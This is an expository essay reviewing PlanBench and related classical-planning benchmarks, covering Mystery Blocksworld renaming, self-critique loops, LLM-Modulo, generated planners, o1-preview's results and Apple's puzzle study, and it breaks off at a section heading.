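# Are PlanBench and other classical planning benchmarks a fair test of reasoning in language models?

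## PlanBench and its first results, 2022 to 2023

PlanBench is a set of planning problems for testing language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University released the first version in June 2022 and has kept testing new models on it. The problems come from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that has had its own programs and competitions for decades. Those programs solve every problem in PlanBench's best-known set in a fraction of a second. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, solved about a third of that set, and almost none when the researchers replaced the ordinary words in the problems with misleading ones. Kambhampati took this as a sign that language models retrieve answers and do not reason, while critics replied that the test was unfair.

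### Classical planning in one example

Solving a planning problem means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. The problem is "classical" when the starting situation is fully known and the effect of every action is certain. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that the solver then only has to deliberate, because it has nothing left to find out about the world.

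The standard teaching example is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves blocks about on a table, one at a time. Suppose that block C stands on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Planning researchers know this instance as the Sussman anomaly, because the two halves of the goal get in each other's way. Whoever puts A on B first must take it off again before B can go on C, and whoever puts B on C at once buries A deeper. The shortest plan has six steps:

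1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Planning programs read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain lists the possible actions, and each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. Unstacking looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
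  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The hand can lift x off y if x is on y, nothing is on x, and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding x, nothing is on y, and those three conditions are no longer true. A separate file lists the instance's blocks, the facts that hold at the start, and the facts that must hold at the end.

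A validator is a program that checks a finished plan against these files. VAL, the one Kambhampati's group uses, starts from the initial list of facts and takes the actions in order. It tests each action's preconditions and then updates the list, which it compares with the goal after the last step. If step 2 above were missing, VAL would stop at "pick up B" and report that the hand is not empty. Any plan that passes counts as correct, even if it takes more steps than necessary, so no human has to judge the answers.

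A classical planner finds the plan. Fast Downward, the planner in most of these comparisons, takes any PDDL problem and searches through the states that the actions can reach. Planners commonly guide the search by estimating the distance left to the goal. They get the estimate by solving an easier version of the problem, such as one in which actions never make a fact false. Three blocks allow only 22 states, counting those in which the hand holds a block, five blocks allow 866, and the number grows very fast from there. Classical planning in general is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than the scheduling and allocation problems that people often call planning.

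### The same problem in other words

A planner has no use for the fact that "stack" is an English word. In 1998 Drew McDermott used this to keep the entrants to the International Planning Competition honest: some of the domains came with disguised names, so that a program with built-in knowledge of a familiar domain would give itself away. Kambhampati's group turned the trick on language models. Their Mystery Blocksworld has the rules of Blocksworld with every term replaced:

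| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up a block from the table | attack |
| unstack a block from another | feast |
| put a block down | succumb |
| stack a block on another | overcome |
| a block is clear | province |
| a block is on the table | planet |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand holds a block | pain |
| one block is on another | craves |

In this vocabulary, the example begins with object C craving object A, and the goal is that A craves B and B craves C. The plan is to feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, and then overcome A from B. The renaming makes no difference to Fast Downward, because the new file describes the same 22 states with the same connections between them. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report that Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in their test set under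 the ordinary names, the misleading names and a set of random ones, in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

### What PlanBench contains

In *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) argued that existing reasoning benchmarks were too simple to support the claims based on them. Their enlarged version, *PlanBench* (2022, revised in 2023), adds that most evidence of planning in language models came from everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from recall.

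PlanBench uses two domains from the planning competitions, Blocksworld and Logistics, and includes a disguised version of each. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. A generator makes random instances, Fast Downward solves them, and fixed templates turn everything into English. The prompt states all the rules, so the model doesn't need to know the domain beforehand. Other templates turn the model's answer back into PDDL for VAL to check. An answer counts as wrong if the templates cannot extract a plan from it.

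Finding a plan is only one of eight kinds of test. GPT-4's scores on Blocksworld with ordinary names varied a good deal between them:

| Test | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Find a valid plan | 206 of 600 (34%) |
| Find a cheapest plan | 198 of 600 (33%) |
| Say whether a given plan works, and if not, why | 352 of 600 (59%) |
| Predict the state after given actions | 191 of 600 (32%) |
| Repair a plan after an unexpected change | 289 of 600 (48%) |
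| Extend a pattern from an example plan | 141 of 500 (28%) |
| Reuse the first part of an example plan | 392 of 600 (65%) |
| Solve the example again with its goal restated (three versions) | 58% to 87% |

Two of these rows are odd. In one version of the restated-goal test, the researchers only shuffled the order of the goal conditions, so GPT-4 could have answered correctly by copying the example plan from the prompt, but it still missed 139 of 600. Predicting the state after given actions requires no search, only the bookkeeping that VAL does, yet GPT-4 did slightly worse at this than at finding plans. If it had been finding plans by simulating the blocks, one would expect it to do better at predicting states. Planning may not be a single skill in language models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) fits statistical models to results on a different set of planning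 tasks and finds that two abilities explain them better than one.

Nearly all the later debate is about the first row. Each of its 600 problems has three to five blocks, and the shortest plan for each takes between 2 and 16 steps.

### GPT-4 and fifty people

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked at plan generation more closely. They ran OpenAI's models on the 600 Blocksworld problems and on 200 Logistics problems, taking one answer per problem, with the randomness in the models' output turned down to zero. Some prompts contained a solved example and some did not. A third kind contained an example in which every step came with the state before it, the reason why the action was allowed, and the state after it. GPT-4 scored as follows on the 600 Blocksworld problems in English:

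| Names | One example | No example | Example with states written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 206 | 210 | 214 |
| Misleading (Mystery) | 26 | 1 | 54 |
| Random strings | 12 | 0 | not run |

GPT-4 was a real advance on earlier models. With one example and ordinary names, GPT-3 had solved 6 of the 600 Blocksworld problems and GPT-3.5 had solved 37. On Logistics, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200. Many of its failed Blocksworld plans were far from correct. When the researchers rechecked its plans under lenient rules that ignored all preconditions and let no action undo a fact, about 39% of the plans still did not reach the goal.

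The human baseline came from 50 people recruited online. Each was given one of the 600 problems, with ordinary names and at most five blocks, along with the same rules the models received and a worked example. Of the 50, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. In a later group of 49 people, 39 produced a valid plan. Neither group tried the Mystery version.

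### From the collapse to "approximate retrieval"

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, gives the interpretation these results became known for. He argues that a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, rather than looking up exact answers as a database does. He calls this approximate retrieval. It can produce a correct plan without any reasoning, and an observer cannot tell from the plan alone whether the model reasoned. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The answer may have revealed something about the first candidate who was asked, but now it mostly shows whether a candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

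Renaming is meant to separate reasoning from pattern matching. The ordinary and Mystery problems differ only in their names, so a solver that works from the stated rules should do equally well on both. The new names remove the link to web text about stacking blocks. GPT-4's score fell from 210 on the ordinary problems to 1 on the Mystery problems, so it must have been relying on the names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in 2023 that its successes were probably pattern matching, since a change of names should not affect reasoning.

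Other observations support the same conclusion. When the group replaced the example plan in the prompt with a different one, an earlier model, InstructGPT-3, failed many of the problems it had previously solved. GPT-4 did not do noticeably better on problems with short solutions than on those with long ones, which would be strange if it were searching for a plan.

However, GPT-4's reliance on the names is weaker evidence of retrieval than it looks. There are at least two possible explanations. The names could have called up remembered solutions, as Kambhampati holds, or they could have made the rules easier to follow, so that a limited ability to work through the steps was enough with familiar words but not without them. Both accounts predict a collapse. GPT-4's results with PDDL prompts suggest that presentation alone matters a good deal. With the ordinary names and no example, it solved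 106 problems in PDDL and 210 in English.

### Is the renaming fair?

The main objection builds on that second account. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Egg Syntax (2024) argues that the disguise makes the problems needlessly hard because its wording conflicts with normal English. "Pain object" is a strange way to state a fact, and one object cannot "feast" another. The templates even have the solver overcome B *from* C to put B onto C. The version with random strings avoids misleading words, but it uses names such as "aqcjuuehivl8auwt" for facts and actions, and Egg Syntax thinks a human reader would find it nearly incomprehensible. On this view, the experiment measures both planning and decipherment. Egg Syntax suggested repeating it with a disguise that respects English grammar, and researchers tried other disguises in 2025 and 2026.

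Some of the group's own material supports the complaint. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the Mystery problems, because its safety filter rated text about attacks and pain as possibly dangerous. The 2023 paper also describes an experiment in which VAL's error messages were fed back to GPT-4. The prompt printed for that experiment has an error in the rule for "overcome", which lists "pain" both among the facts that become true and among those that become false.

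One of the group's answers is that renaming does not affect planners and so should not affect reasoning. This is a weak reply because it assumes what is in dispute. If people also did badly with sixteen-character names, nobody would conclude that people cannot reason. The random names are a better answer because they carry no false associations and GPT-4 failed on them just as badly, though they are themselves hard to read.

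A 2024 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues is the best evidence that strange vocabulary isn't the whole problem. They added an explanation of every fact and action in terms of blocks, a hand and a table to the Mystery prompt, and suggested that the model work in those terms and translate its answer back at the end. Language models translate between formats well, so if vocabulary were the whole problem, GPT-4 should have scored close to the 35% it achieved when the problems were in plain words, but it scored 10%.

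I think that figure counts against both simple explanations. It is far above the 1 in 600 that GPT-4 managed without the key or an example, so interpretation was part of the difficulty, but most of the gap remained. GPT-4 could translate and could solve a fair share of plain problems, but it could not reliably combine the two skills. This is a serious weakness, though a narrower one than being unable to reason.

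In one transcript from the 2023 study, GPT-4 had to write out the state before each action. It listed the facts correctly, with "planet" true of objects B and C only, then said it could attack object D because "planet object D" was satisfied. A reader can see the mistake without knowing what "planet" means, because D is not on the list. This is only one example, but it suggests that GPT-4 was failing to check its claims against the state, which clearer English would not obviously fix.

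### Three questions about fairness

Much of the later quarrel comes from treating three questions as one.

A wrong plan does not necessarily show that a model cannot reason. The model may have no method, but it may also have misread the rules, lost track of a block halfway, or had no chance to write out intermediate steps. The prompts without an example told the models to give only the actions, whereas the researchers advised their human participants to have pen and paper at hand. Writing the states out barely helped GPT-4 on problems with ordinary names, which counts against the last explanation, but it raised the score on the Mystery problems from 26 to 54. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, solved about half of the Mystery problems, so disguising the names had not put the task beyond all language models.

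In 2023 Kambhampati's group trained GPT-3 on 1,000 additional Blocksworld problems with their solutions, and its score rose to 122 of 600. Kambhampati's view is that even a much better result would not have shown reasoning, because the training would only have turned planning into a task for memory. The worry is reasonable, and it grows as a public benchmark ages and enters training data. But sceptics still need to say what kind of success would count as evidence of reasoning. The obvious candidate is performance that holds up when the names in the problems are changed, which is the standard that the group's own argument implies.

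Comparing GPT-4 with Fast Downward, a specialised planner, is right for anyone who needs plans, but it sets too strict a standard for reasoning, because the people in the study would fail it as well. Fast Downward receives a formal description of each problem and guarantees that its plans are correct, while GPT-4 had to read the problem in English with a general-purpose network. Fast Downward was far better in 2023, and its results also prove that the problems are solvable and that renaming doesn't change their structure. Human performance is a better standard for reasoning, and on problems with ordinary names people scored 78% and GPT-4 about 35%. The study has no human score for the Mystery problems, which are the main evidence for the claim that GPT-4 relies on retrieval.

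## Prompting, self-critique and external tools, 2023 to 2024

GPT-4 scored about 35% on Blocksworld when it gave a single answer to each problem after seeing at most one solved example. If a better way of asking raises the score, the low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Researchers therefore tried showing models a procedure, having them check their own plans, connecting them to a validator, and asking them for a program instead of a plan.

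### Teaching a procedure in the prompt

A chain-of-thought prompt contains solved examples with the intermediate steps written out, so that the model writes similar steps before its own answer. Its advocates held that such examples could teach a model a method without any retraining. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on a very easy kind of Blocksworld problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The solver only has to find the bottom block and then stack the others in the order that the goal gives. The towers had 3 to 20 blocks, while the examples showed towers of two or three. The prompts ranged from advice that fits any problem to a recipe for this one class, and the models solved these shares of 261 problems:

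| Prompt | Meant for | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Any problem | 4% | 19% | 10% |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any problem | 5% | 21% | 10% |
| Examples that check each action against the state | Any PDDL domain | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| Examples that unstack everything, then rebuild | All of Blocksworld | 51% | 37% | 37% |
| Examples that build one tower from the table | This class only | 59% | 41% | 25% |

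GPT-4 scored below 9% when given solved examples from the same narrow class without the reasoning, so the written steps did help. The narrowest prompt raised GPT-4's score by about 55 points. The general Blocksworld method came within eight points of that gain on GPT-4 and did better than the narrowest prompt on Claude 3 Opus, which does not quite fit the paper's claim that no other prompt came near it. However, the general method also covers problems that begin with stacks to take apart, and its prompt brought no meaningful improvement on Blocksworld problems in general.

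With every prompt, accuracy dropped sharply once the towers grew taller than those in the examples. This is the main evidence that the models had not learned a general procedure. A tower of 20 blocks takes the same two actions as a tower of three, repeated more often, so a solver that knows the procedure can build either. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the look of the examples, which works well only on problems that resemble them.

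Accuracy would also fall on longer problems if a model knew the method but made occasional mistakes. If it got each action right 98% of the time, it would finish a three-block tower, which takes four actions, 92% of the time, but a 20-block tower, which takes 38, only 46% of the time. The paper tests this explanation on a different task, simplifying long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 one-step calculations can occur, and five models got all of them right, yet accuracy still fell as the expressions grew. The paper concludes that the models had not learned the method, but this conclusion is too strong, because simplifying a long expression also requires finding the next operation and copying out the rest, and testing the calculations one at a time does not measure mistakes in those steps. On a task that requires keeping track of less information,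 following a coin through a series of flips, GPT-4 Turbo stayed above 90% until the series reached 31 steps.

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) attributes planning failures to the chain-of-thought format. A chain of thought tends to continue without revisiting earlier steps, while many planning problems require the solver to backtrack from a bad choice. This may well explain failures on harder problems, but building a tower from blocks on the table never requires backtracking.

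### Models that check their own plans

Checking a plan ought to be easier than finding one, since the checker only has to follow the actions in order. Several research groups had reported that models improved their answers by criticising their own work. Kambhampati's group was doubtful, arguing that there is no reason to expect checking to be easier for a system that retrieves text.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested a loop in which one GPT-4 call proposed a plan and another judged it. If the judge found a fault, its explanation went into the next request, for up to 15 rounds. On 100 Blocksworld problems, this loop produced 55 valid plans, compared with 40 from a single answer and 88 from the same loop with the plan validator VAL as the judge. GPT-4 was too lenient a judge, approving the final plan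 in 38 of the 45 runs that ended with an invalid one.

The 84% rate understates how well GPT-4 judged plans, because the loop stops at the first approval and any bad plan GPT-4 caught was sent back for revision and not counted. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, also had GPT-4 judge a fixed set of plans. It approved 17 of 45 faulty plans taken from its own output, or 38%. That is still far too many for a loop, because if each faulty plan has a 38% chance of approval, one of the first three will be approved about three times in four.

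The same study added two other tasks. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver gives each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. A "sound" verifier in this table is an ordinary program that never approves a wrong answer:

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as judge | Sound verifier reports the first error | 15 separate tries, sound verifier picks |
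|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Outside Blocksworld, GPT-4 mostly made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers, including 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery plans. This is how checking could make a score lower than that of the first guess.

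The last column comes from asking the same question 15 times without feedback and having the verifier pick out a correct answer. On three of the four tasks this recovered most or all of the gain, and Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the criticism hardly matters. The exception is Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 68% by repeated guessing but 87% with VAL's feedback on which action had failed and why, so it made some use of the information.

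Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a very different result in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They told Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model without long hidden reasoning, exactly how to check a plan. For each action, it had to copy the preconditions from the domain definition, say whether each one held, and write out the resulting state. With up to ten rounds of checking and revision, its accuracy on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote among five checks raised it to 89.3%, and using VAL as the judge instead raised it to only 91.5%.

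The new result did not come simply from a better model. Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini with the older prompts from Kambhampati's group, which makes it possible to see where the improvement came from:

| Set-up for Gemini 1.5 Pro | One answer | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Older prompts, English | 19% | 19% |
| Older prompts, English, checker reasons first | 20% | 30% |
| Older prompts, PDDL | 40% | 47% |
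| Older prompts, PDDL, checker reasons first | 39% | 65% |
| 16 solved examples, PDDL, action-by-action check | 50% | 86% |

With the older English prompts, Gemini gained almost nothing from criticising itself. Switching to PDDL helped, and so did letting the checker reason before its verdict. The detailed instructions raised accuracy from 56% to about 80% on a separate set of 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, while simply asking the model to verify the plan by chain of thought raised it by about one point. The gains also depended partly on the model. GPT-4o rose from 43% to 64% with the full method, but the much smaller Gemma 2 did not improve on Blocksworld at all. In the earlier study, asking GPT-4 to reason before judging did not improve its score on Blocksworld, though it raised its score on the Game of 24 from 3% to 32%.

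The instructions describe VAL's procedure for the model to carry out in text. They never mention blocks, and the same wording raised accuracy on a set of Logistics problems from 61% to 93%. So a language model could follow a general procedure across domains from instructions alone, which one would not expect from the conclusion of *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*. Gemini still made errors when checking plans, and the most common was again approving a bad one. On the problems with up to seven blocks, it reached 80% as the judge, compared with 93% for VAL.

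On a disguised version of Blocksworld, self-critique with voting raised the score from 22% to 38%. Using the plan validator VAL as the judge instead gave 37%, so the remaining difficulty was in coming up with a good plan. Kambhampati's group had shown that GPT-4 could not reliably check plans with the prompts they used, but their broader claim that language models cannot verify plans turned out to be wrong.

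### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati's own remedy was to leave the checking to other programs. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A translator, which can be the same model, puts the plan into the format that each checking program needs.
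3. "Hard" critics check correctness, such as whether the actions are possible or the trip stays within budget. "Soft" critics judge matters of style and preference, and these can be language models.
4. A controller collects the objections and adds them to the model's next prompt.
5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the permitted rounds run out.

People help set up each new domain by correcting the description of its actions, and users state the problems. They take no part in the loop itself, partly because a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the solution.

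The guarantee comes entirely from the hard critics. If VAL has a correct description of the actions, any plan it accepts is valid, however poor the model is, but the model may never propose a valid plan. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 reached 82% on Blocksworld, 70% on Logistics and only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld. The printed prompt for the Mystery Blocksworld experiment contains the faulty rule for "overcome".

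Kambhampati and colleagues admit that a planner such as Fast Downward needs far less computation wherever one applies. They defend the loop for problems that nobody can state fully in a planner's language. One objection is that such problems seldom come with a verifier either. Bohnet and colleagues, for instance, call it unrealistic to assume a perfect verifier for most planning tasks of interest.

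The reply is that each critic can check only part of a plan. In planning a space mission, no single authority certifies the whole plan, and each specialist confirms only that they have no objection in their own area. A language model can also help write the critics, with a person checking the result. The group tried this on a travel-planning benchmark where GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 0.7% with the best prompting methods. The model helped list the constraints to check and wrote code for several critics, and the loop then did about six times as well as the baselines.

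That answers the objection only in part. A sixfold gain is large, but starting from 0.7% it still leaves the great majority of trips without an acceptable plan. The guarantee also covers only the constraints the critics check, so a plan can violate one that nobody thought of. La Malfa and colleagues found in 2026 that adding an external planner helped one model greatly and another not at all.

The 82% is a score for GPT-4 and VAL together, so it cannot show that GPT-4 plans. But it weakens the argument that the original 34% was a sign GPT-4 could only recall plans, because a model that can repair its plan after being told which precondition failed is doing more than repeating a remembered one.

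### Writing a planner instead of a plan

All of these methods call the language model again for every new problem. The alternative is to ask it once for a program that solves every problem in a domain. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the PDDL rules of a domain and two sample problems. They asked it first for a summary of the domain, then for a strategy that needs no search, and finally for a Python function that implements it. Their system ran the function on a few training problems and reported any crash, time-out or invalid plan to GPT-4 for correction, up to four times. They then tested the program on 30 new problems without calling GPT-4 again.

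The researchers repeated this ten times in each of seven domains, and again with neutral labels such as "predicate1" in place of all the names:

| Domain | Task | Solved | Solved without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Cross a grid with hills and water | 100% | 11% |
| Delivery | Take newspapers to several places | 90% | 10% |
| Gripper | Move balls between rooms with two hands | 90% | 10% |
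| Ferry | Ship cars between islands, one at a time | 80% | 0% |
| Heavy | Stack items so that each rests on a heavier one | 60% | 0% |
| Spanner | Collect spanners along a one-way corridor and tighten nuts | 10% | 0% |
| Miconic | Run lifts in several buildings | 1% | 0% |

A program nearly always solved either all of the new problems or none of them, so 90% means that roughly nine programs in ten worked. The programs also worked on much larger problems, as in the Heavy domain, where the training problems had 3 to 10 objects and the new ones had 100 to 250. Silver and colleagues invented that domain, so it could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The successful programs ran faster than LAMA, a leading classical planner built on Fast Downward.

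GPT-4's failures were mistakes about the domain. In Spanner, it usually proposed collecting all the spanners first and then tightening the nuts, although it is impossible to go back along the corridor. Error messages seldom fixed these mistakes, because GPT-4 tended to respond with small local corrections to its code. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) therefore aims to improve the strategy as well as the program.

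Later researchers kept the search algorithm and had the model write only some of the functions it uses. In *Thought of Search* (2024), Katz and colleagues at IBM had the model write two functions, one that lists the possible next states from a given state and one that recognises the goal. A standard search algorithm then used them to find a plan. Corrêa and colleagues (2025) had the planner handle the rules and the model write a heuristic, the function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A bad heuristic can misdirect the search, but any plan it finds is still valid, whereas a mistake in the function that lists the next states can produce illegal plans.

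Silver's method takes at most seven exchanges with the model per domain, whereas Bohnet and colleagues needed about 6,000 calls to work through 1,000 Blocksworld problems, and about 14,000 with five-way voting. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole field is moving towards generated planners because they need fewer model calls and because people can verify a program once and then reuse it. Models that write plans directly can't guarantee that they will find a plan or that it will be valid. However, verifying a planner is harder than verifying a plan. VAL can check whether a single plan works, but a program that passes ten training problems may still fail on the eleventh, though this rarely happened in Silver's experiments.

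If a model writes a correct planner, the kind of planner determines whether the model has shown the ability that PlanBench tests. Breadth-first search is a standard textbook algorithm, so a model can reproduce it from memory and needs only to translate the rules of the domain into code. The programs GPT-4 wrote in Silver's study are better evidence of reasoning because the prompt ruled out search. To write a working program for Heavy, GPT-4 had to work out that the heaviest item goes into the box first and how to identify that item from a list of pairwise comparisons.

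PlanBench also requires the solver to track the state through every step, which GPT-4 did poorly. If the model writes a program instead, the computer tracks the state. Similarly, a programmer who can write a correct sorting routine would probably make mistakes sorting a thousand numbers by hand, but nobody takes those mistakes as proof that the programmer does not understand sorting. Critics of Apple's puzzle study made a related point in 2025 when they proposed letting models answer with a program.

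GPT-4 still depended on names when it wrote code. With the neutral labels in Silver's experiment, the share of problems solved fell to 11% or less in every domain, even though the labels carried no misleading associations and were much easier to read than PlanBench's random strings.

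## OpenAI's o1 and Apple's puzzle study, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes intermediate steps in a long hidden chain of thought before replying, without being told how. OpenAI had trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Such systems are called reasoning models, or "large reasoning models" in the papers of Kambhampati's group. Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on PlanBench within a week of its release, and added more tests that October in an extended version of their paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*.

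### What o1-preview could solve

| Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| 600 Blocksworld, ordinary names | 97.8% |
| 600 Blocksworld, misleading names (Mystery) | 52.8% |
| 600 Blocksworld, random names | 37.3% |
| 110 larger Blocksworld, ordinary names | 23.6% |
| 200 Logistics, ordinary names | 94% |
| 200 Logistics, random names | 52% |
| 55 Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid) | 12.7% |

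The best earlier model had solved 62.6% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, and people had scored 78%. No earlier model had reached 5% on the Mystery version. The group made up new random names for this test in case the Mystery vocabulary had entered o1-preview's training data. o1-preview still solved 224 of the 600 problems. By the group's own argument about renaming, this is evidence of reasoning, though the names still mattered.

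The larger Blocksworld problems had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Most of those that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. It made more mistakes per step as the problems grew, because a constant error rate cannot explain the drop in accuracy. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the small problems. Even if those had all taken only two steps, it would have finished a 40-step plan 64% of the time at the same error rate per step. In one printed answer, it put block B on block C at the fourth step, although block E was still on C.

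Two things may have made the drop steeper. The printed prompt is in English for a small problem but in PDDL for a larger one, and GPT-4 had done much worse in PDDL. The early version of o1-preview also seemed to have a limit on the length of its hidden text, which Valmeekam and colleagues say may have lowered its best possible score.

They also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible, gave an empty plan for 19 and gave a full but wrong plan for the other 54. It sometimes justified a wrong answer by interpreting the rules too loosely, for instance by counting A as "on" C because A was on B and B was on C. With random names, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

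The extended version also covered scheduling, with uneven results. The smaller o1-mini solved 96% of the graph-colouring problems on which GPT-4 had scored 16%, but o1-preview produced acceptable itineraries for only 10% of a set of travel problems. When Valmeekam and colleagues connected o1-preview to an external verifier, as in LLM-Modulo, its score on the larger Blocksworld problems rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds. Seven independent attempts at each problem, each with a 23.6% chance of success, would have solved about 85% of them, or fewer if some problems were harder than others. o1-preview therefore probably used the verifier's feedback, although the researchers could not see how because its chain of thought was hidden.

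### From approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning

These results led Valmeekam and colleagues to write that o1 seemed to have been trained to be an "approximate reasoner", though they still described ordinary language models as approximate retrievers. OpenAI had not published the details of how o1 worked, but the group guessed that it was somewhat like AlphaGo, the Go program that learned which moves tend to win, with pieces of a chain of thought in place of moves.

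The group had treated planning as beyond retrieval, so it made a substantial concession when it accepted that a system built around a language model could do some planning by other means. Its remaining objection was that the improvement was neither general nor robust.

Kambhampati also warned against assuming that a model's chain of thought is the reasoning behind its answer. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus summarises several papers in which Kambhampati's group argued that the written steps do not always match what a model does. In one of them, the group reported that a model can write steps that look correct and then give a wrong answer. Kambhampati objects to calling this text "thinking" because people then read too much into it.

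The warning is sound, but it doesn't show that reasoning models don't reason. VAL checks the plan, not the text before it. Even if that text is a poor record of how the model found the plan, a valid plan for a problem with new names still needs an explanation. In a message to Marcus, Kambhampati wrote that reasoning models learn to approximate running an algorithm over greater and greater lengths. That would fit o1-preview's results, which were nearly perfect on short problems and poor on long ones.

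### Do cost and guarantees belong in the test?

o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. It took 40 seconds on an average ordinary problem and 111 seconds on one with random names. Fast Downward, which took a quarter of a second per problem and guaranteed its plans, cost practically nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that evaluations of reasoning models must therefore take account of efficiency, cost and guarantees.

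They are right that cost and guarantees matter when choosing a tool. But the price of a call depends on what OpenAI charges, so it is weak evidence of how the model arrives at a plan. Requiring guarantees is too strict a standard for reasoning, as it was for GPT-4, and where a verifier exists, it can supply them afterwards. On the larger problems, adding a verifier even lowered o1-preview's cost per problem solved from about $2.00 to about $1.29.

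The amount of work a solver does is more relevant to reasoning than its price, because a solver that tries thousands of combinations may understand little about the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues found that the length of o1-preview's hidden text did not correspond to how much search a Blocksworld problem requires. This result is hard to interpret because Blocksworld can be solved without search, by putting every block on the table and rebuilding the towers. A solver that uses this method does not need to work harder on problems that are difficult for a search program.

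### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, took the question of length further. The researchers, at Apple, wanted tests that they could make harder one step at a time and that were less likely than published mathematics problems to be in the training data. They chose four puzzles and wrote simulators to check every move:

| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
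|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
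| Blocks World | Interleave two stacks of blocks into one | About 30 blocks |

Apple's study mainly compared related models with and without long chains of thought: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two modes, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest ones.

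The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The chains then became shorter, although the models were far below their output limit. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a basic limit on how far extra thinking can help.

In another experiment, Apple's researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. This is striking for the Tower of Hanoi, because the algorithm determines every move. Critics suggested that the models already knew this famous algorithm and so gained nothing from reading it again. In response, the revised paper reports the same experiment on Checker Jumping, but that algorithm is a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from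 dead ends. The models still had to find the solution, so this experiment doesn't show that they failed to follow prescribed steps.

### Did the models run out of room?

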